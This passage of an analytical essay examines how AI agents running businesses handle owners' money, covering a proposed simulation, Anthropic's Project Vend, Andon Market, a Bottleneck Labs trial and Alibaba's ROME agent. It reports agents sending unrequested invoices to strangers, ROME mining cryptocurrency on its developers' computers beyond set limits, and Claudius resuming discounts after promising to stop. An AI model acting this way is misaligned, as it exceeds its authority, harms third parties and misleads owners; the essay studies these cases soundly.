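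People in the reporting study also found the models' answers more persuasive than human ones. They followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation, but tended to discount it and sometimes reacted against it when it didn't. An agent that proposes to keep this quarter's profit will usually be able to explain why. If owners react as these participants did, a good explanation may persuade them even if the investment isn't worthwhile.

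The reporting study is limited as evidence about concealment because the models gave their view of a dilemma in which they had nothing to gain or lose. A test of concealment would need an agent whose target is harder to reach if it reports honestly.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives an agent spare cash, increasingly poor projects to choose from and an owner to pay. An experiment with all three could be fairly simple. Each agent would run an identical firm and decide once a year how much to invest, how much to keep in the bank and how much to pay the owner.

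Suppose the firm brings in £100,000 in the first year and would go on earning that much without new investment. It has £60,000 of projects that earn 10 per cent a year for ever, but the supply shrinks by £15,000 each year until none are left. Any further projects earn 3 per cent, as does money in the bank. The owner could earn 8 per cent elsewhere. A manager who served her perfectly would do this:

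| Year | Cash coming in | Invested at 10 per cent | Paid to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100,000 | £60,000 | £40,000 |
| 2 | £106,000 | £45,000 | £61,000 |
| 3 | £110,500 | £30,000 | £80,500 |
| 4 | £113,500 | £15,000 | £98,500 |
| 5 | £115,000 | None | £115,000 |

The falling returns make it possible to distinguish between managers who look alike in the first year. An agent that paid the owners £40,000 every year would seem reliable, and its first payment would be exactly right, but by the end of the fifth year it would have kept £195,000 that the firm had no good use for.

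The simulator records every project's true return, so the researchers could measure each kind of loss separately. Spending the first year's spare £40,000 on projects that earn 3 per cent would cost the owner far more than paying it out a year late, as the earlier examples showed. Money the agent spent on something unrelated to the business would count as taking.

The agents would differ only in their instructions. One group could be told to maximise final cash, as in CEO-Bench, and another to stay solvent, as in EnterpriseArena. Others could be told to pursue growth, or simply to "run the business well". A last group would have to pay out any cash it couldn't expect to invest at an 8 per cent return. If the first two groups hoarded cash and the last one paid it out, the instructions would be the cause, and owners could fix the problem by writing better ones. If the last group also held money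 back, the researchers would need to look for a reason in the agents' training.

That reason could still be bad judgement. To check, the researchers could tell half the agents in each group what every project would earn and have the other half estimate it from past results. Agents that over-invest only when they have to estimate are making forecasting mistakes, while agents that over-invest even when they know the true returns have some other reason to keep the money in the firm.

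A few additions to the simulation would cover the habits described above. Researchers could give some agents the life story from the escalation study and put two agents in charge of some firms. Each agent could write the owner a yearly report, which the researchers would compare with the simulator's records. Halfway through, the owner could ask for a specific sum, which doesn't happen in the Chinese case, and the researchers could see whether the agent paid, delayed or argued.

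The experiment would need many more than three runs for each model. If an agent never withheld money in three runs, its true rate of withholding could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 300 such runs, the upper limit would be about 1 per cent. The best run of Claude Fable 5 in CEO-Bench cost $265 in model fees, so 300 runs of that length would cost around $80,000 for each instruction. But a firm that makes one decision a year would need far fewer steps than a software company with 34 tools, so the actual cost should be much lower.

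## AI agents given real money

Nobody has run that experiment with real money, but since 2025 several companies have given AI agents a shop, a bank account or a large amount of computing power. Most ventures were small and lost money, so the agents had few profits to keep from their owners. The ventures do show where an owner's money can go when the agent in charge has no personal use for it.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

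In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked it and acted as the wholesaler. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by workplace chat.

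Willison's blog post *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and gave Claudius the task of generating profits. An agent that took this literally would have nobody to pay profits to, because an owner may leave them in his own firm for as long as he likes.

Staff talked Claudius into issuing discount codes for its shop, and it gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. On an item that costs $8 and sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius said it would drop discount codes, but it resumed them within days. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

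Other losses had nothing to do with generosity. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. An auditor who found a human manager doing this would suspect fraud, but Claudius had nothing to gain from it. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

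Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which newer versions of Claude ran the shop as Claudius. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The business also opened in New York and London before it could reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Anthropic made that decision because staff in its other offices wanted a shop too, so the expansion was not empire building by Claudius.

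Anthropic also put a second agent, named Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, required its approval for all financial decisions and ended one message with "Build the empire." Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many.

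Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. This weakens the case for copying Chandler's general office by having one agent watch another, at least when both come from the same supplier.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both set-ups in their newsroom. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

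The second phase in Anthropic's offices is the only one of these ventures known to have made a regular profit. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any payment to an owner or any request for one.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market on a shopping street in San Francisco, under a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent built on Claude, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). In a post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs said Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna chose the stock, held about 20 job interviews and hired staff. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported.

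Andon Market's website named Luna as "Owner", the title the agent also had in Project Vend. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and ran the shop, with advisers at Andon Labs. When the interviewer asked how the shop made money, Luna answered that its sales would cover rent, operating costs "and hopefully profit", but did not mention who would receive the profit. But the shop belongs to Vendings and Stuff, a company that Claudius named and Andon Labs wholly owns.

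By August the balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes Luna as "down $62,000" after four months, but that was probably the amount left, since other reports give a similar balance. In mid-September etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) put the balance at a little over $60,000. By then the shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using its models.

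These figures probably understate the loss. If the shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, it has spent about $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the model fees ($20,000) would leave only $2,500 of that for stock and the wages of two or three people. Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills from other funds, so the venture has almost certainly cost it more than $40,000.

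Luna granted every request for time off, including last-minute ones that forced the shop to close for lack of staff. It excused 27 late arrivals without issuing a warning. When an employee who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna immediately offered to send it through a payment service where it had no account.

Andon Labs described Luna's leniency in an August blog post, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs staff eventually prompted Luna to look for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. SFGate, a local news site quoted by Slashdot,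 reported that the employee had also charged snacks to the shop's credit card. The employee's snack purchases are the only skimming reported at Andon Market.

Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, blamed the losses on Luna's leniency and weak business sense. The leniency cannot explain much of the loss, because sales of $20,000 over five months averaged about $130 a day. Even closing for 20 full days would have lost the shop less than $3,000 in sales.

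Poor trading probably mattered much more. Luna placed large, unnecessary orders in its first weeks, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) gives an example in its title. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop may not suit its street, since SFGate's reporter found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon.

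The owner may not mind the loss. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. In September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that lets other people hand their businesses to AI agents. Andon Labs, quoted in Key4Biz's *Andon Market*, gives a different reason for the shop. It expects AI-run businesses to arrive anyway and would rather be there to monitor them. On either account, Andon Labs benefits from the shop in ways the balance doesn't show, so we can infer little from the $40,000 about whether Luna serves its owner badly.

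Luna has described aims other than profit. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna said it ran a shop instead of mining bitcoin because a real business taught it things that "pure computation" couldn't. An agent that put its own learning ahead of profit would have the kind of personal want that matters to an owner. But Luna wrote this for the shop's readers, and none of the spending reported so far looks like an attempt to learn at the owner's expense.

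Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. The boom in the title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) refers to the café's first two weeks, when many of the customers may have come out of curiosity.

### Seven agents with $300 each

The research company Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models a computer, a bank account with $300 and the means to take payments. It gave them all 72 hours and the same instruction, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) reports that the models made nothing, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

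The agents spent about $360 of their combined $2,100. Bottleneck Labs also paid about $2,800 in fees to run the models, nearly nine-tenths of its total loss. An agent that did nothing for all 72 hours would have cost its owner less than any agent that worked.

Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. This resembles the quiet life, but it cost the owner little because a sleeping agent runs up few fees. The instructions mentioned only making money, so the agents may not have considered the fees. The $1,740 left in their accounts was not hoarded either, because the agents had found nothing worth buying and nobody had asked for the money back.

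Two of the agents tried to collect money from strangers by sending them unrequested invoices. Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that audited software projects and emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email providers blocked it. It then found that the payment company Stripe would email an invoice to anyone on its behalf, and it sent out 50 invoices for between $49 and $599, totaling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered. In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok sent $81 of invoices after emailing hundreds of job seekers it had found on an online forum. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice.

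If anyone had paid, the money would have gone to the owner's business, and the owner would have had to deal with the complaints, the refunds and possibly the courts. The agents took their instruction further than its writer wanted. An owner who looked only at the amount billed would have thought Qwen was the best of the seven. Grok's $5 is a small example of the same problem, because it would have counted as revenue although nobody had bought anything.

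### A company bought to double its revenue

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced in July 2026 that it planned to buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million and have its AI run the business. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would handle only legal duties such as signing documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). As of 23 July, Skyfall had not announced a purchase, and Gizmodo reported that the start-up's website was inviting business owners to sell.

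Skyfall's target is to double the company's revenue within six months. Suppose it buys a firm with monthly sales of $25,000 and a monthly profit of $8,000. If the AI spends an extra $30,000 a month on advertising, and this brings in another $25,000 of sales that cost nothing to supply, it hits the target but cuts the monthly profit to $3,000. The spending might still pay off if the new customers subscribe for years, but the AI would hit the target whether or not they stayed. The target makes the AI a sales maximiser like the manager in Baumol's model, but without a minimum profit to meet.

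Skyfall's plan does not mention payouts. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business* that the purchase is meant to demonstrate Skyfall's own technology, so the company may not need them. Doubling a small firm's revenue would probably help Skyfall's reputation more than a few thousand dollars a month in dividends would help its finances. An ordinary buyer who set the same revenue target would not get that benefit.

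### Computing power used to mine cryptocurrency

ROME is an AI agent that a research team affiliated with Alibaba was developing. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how ROME trained by practising tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During the training, security alarms alerted the team that ROME was attempting to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computing power to earn digital money. The computing power belonged to its developers, who had provided it for training. Axios drew attention to the incident in March 2026 with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

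The developers described the behaviour as spontaneous and "unanticipated". They reported that the model mined without being prompted to, outside the limits they had meant to set. They then tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training to discourage unsafe behaviour.

Axios doesn't report how much computing power ROME used, whether it earned any currency, or who would have received it. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered its questions. It's also unclear why ROME was mining. Omohundro's argument that resources help with almost any goal would explain the mining if ROME had a plan for the money, but nobody has reported one. ROME may have been trying out something it had learned from text about what people do with powerful computers. Nobody has identified a proxy score, like the one in Pinter's model, that mining would have improved.

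### Where each owner's money went

Besides the ways of losing money set out at the start, these cases need a category for generosity to third parties, where the agent gives the owner's money to customers, staff or suppliers because they ask for it. In the table, "incompetence" means honest bad judgement. Some of the classifications are debatable.

| Case | What the owner lost | Who received it | Kind of loss |
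|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Discounts, gifts and cubes sold below cost | Customers | Generosity and incompetence |
| Project Vend, second phase | Refunds and store credits | Customers | Generosity |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom | The entire stock | Reporters | Generosity, under deliberate pressure |
| Andon Market | About $40,000 of the budget, plus other costs | Mainly suppliers, the landlord, staff and Anthropic | Mostly incompetence, with some generosity |
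| Bottleneck Labs | About $3,160 | Mainly the companies that supplied the models | Incompetence; the invoices were misdirected effort |
| ROME | An unknown amount of computing power | Unknown | Closest to taking |
| Skyfall AI | Nothing yet | Nobody | The target invites over-expansion |

None of the cases is an example of hoarding. ROME is the closest to an example of taking, but it did not run a business, and we don't know whether it had any use for the proceeds.

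Jensen and Meckling counted friendly relations with staff as a perquisite, and Luna's indulgence of late employees looks much the same in the accounts. If that indulgence comes from training to be helpful, as Anthropic suspects Claudius's did, then the taste for perquisites (t in Jensen and Meckling's model) isn't zero for these agents, even though they consume nothing themselves. This weakens the model's most optimistic prediction, that a manager with no household would waste nothing.

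### From loss-making shops to profitable firms

These trials provide very little evidence about hoarding. Managers can hoard only the money a firm makes beyond what it can usefully invest, and most of these firms never made any money. Bottleneck Labs' agents had three days to start a business from nothing, and Luna is five months into running a new shop. If either had kept back every dollar it earned, its owner would have had good reason to approve.

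The model fees will probably matter less in larger firms. At Andon Market they equalled the shop's revenue, about $4,000 a month or $48,000 a year. The same fees would be less than 5 per cent of a $1 million profit, although a larger firm would presumably need its agent to do more work. An owner should still count them when comparing an agent with a salaried manager.

Anthropic's employees and the Journal's reporters tried to trick the agent more often than ordinary customers do, which made those trials unusually hard. Luna's trial was unusually easy in one respect, because staff at Andon Labs could step in whenever it broke its rules, and they did so several times over employment law. The models also changed quickly. Newer models, better tools and stricter procedures turned a loss into a profit between the two phases of Project Vend, so the incompetence in these trials is not necessarily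 permanent.

Generosity is the weakness most likely to matter in a profitable firm, because a small concession on sales takes a large share of the profit. Suppose a firm has sales of $1 million and a profit of $100,000. If its agent gives customers discounts that average 5 percentage points more than necessary, the profit will halve. Even if the agent then pays out all the remaining profit as instructed, the owner will receive $50,000 instead of $100,000.

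An agent that finds it hard to refuse anyone would presumably find it hard to refuse its owner too. I suspect Claudius would agree at once if its owner asked for a dividend. That is an advantage over an executive who wants to stay independent. But customers and employees ask for things every day, while an owner might ask four times a year, and by then other people may already have most of the money.
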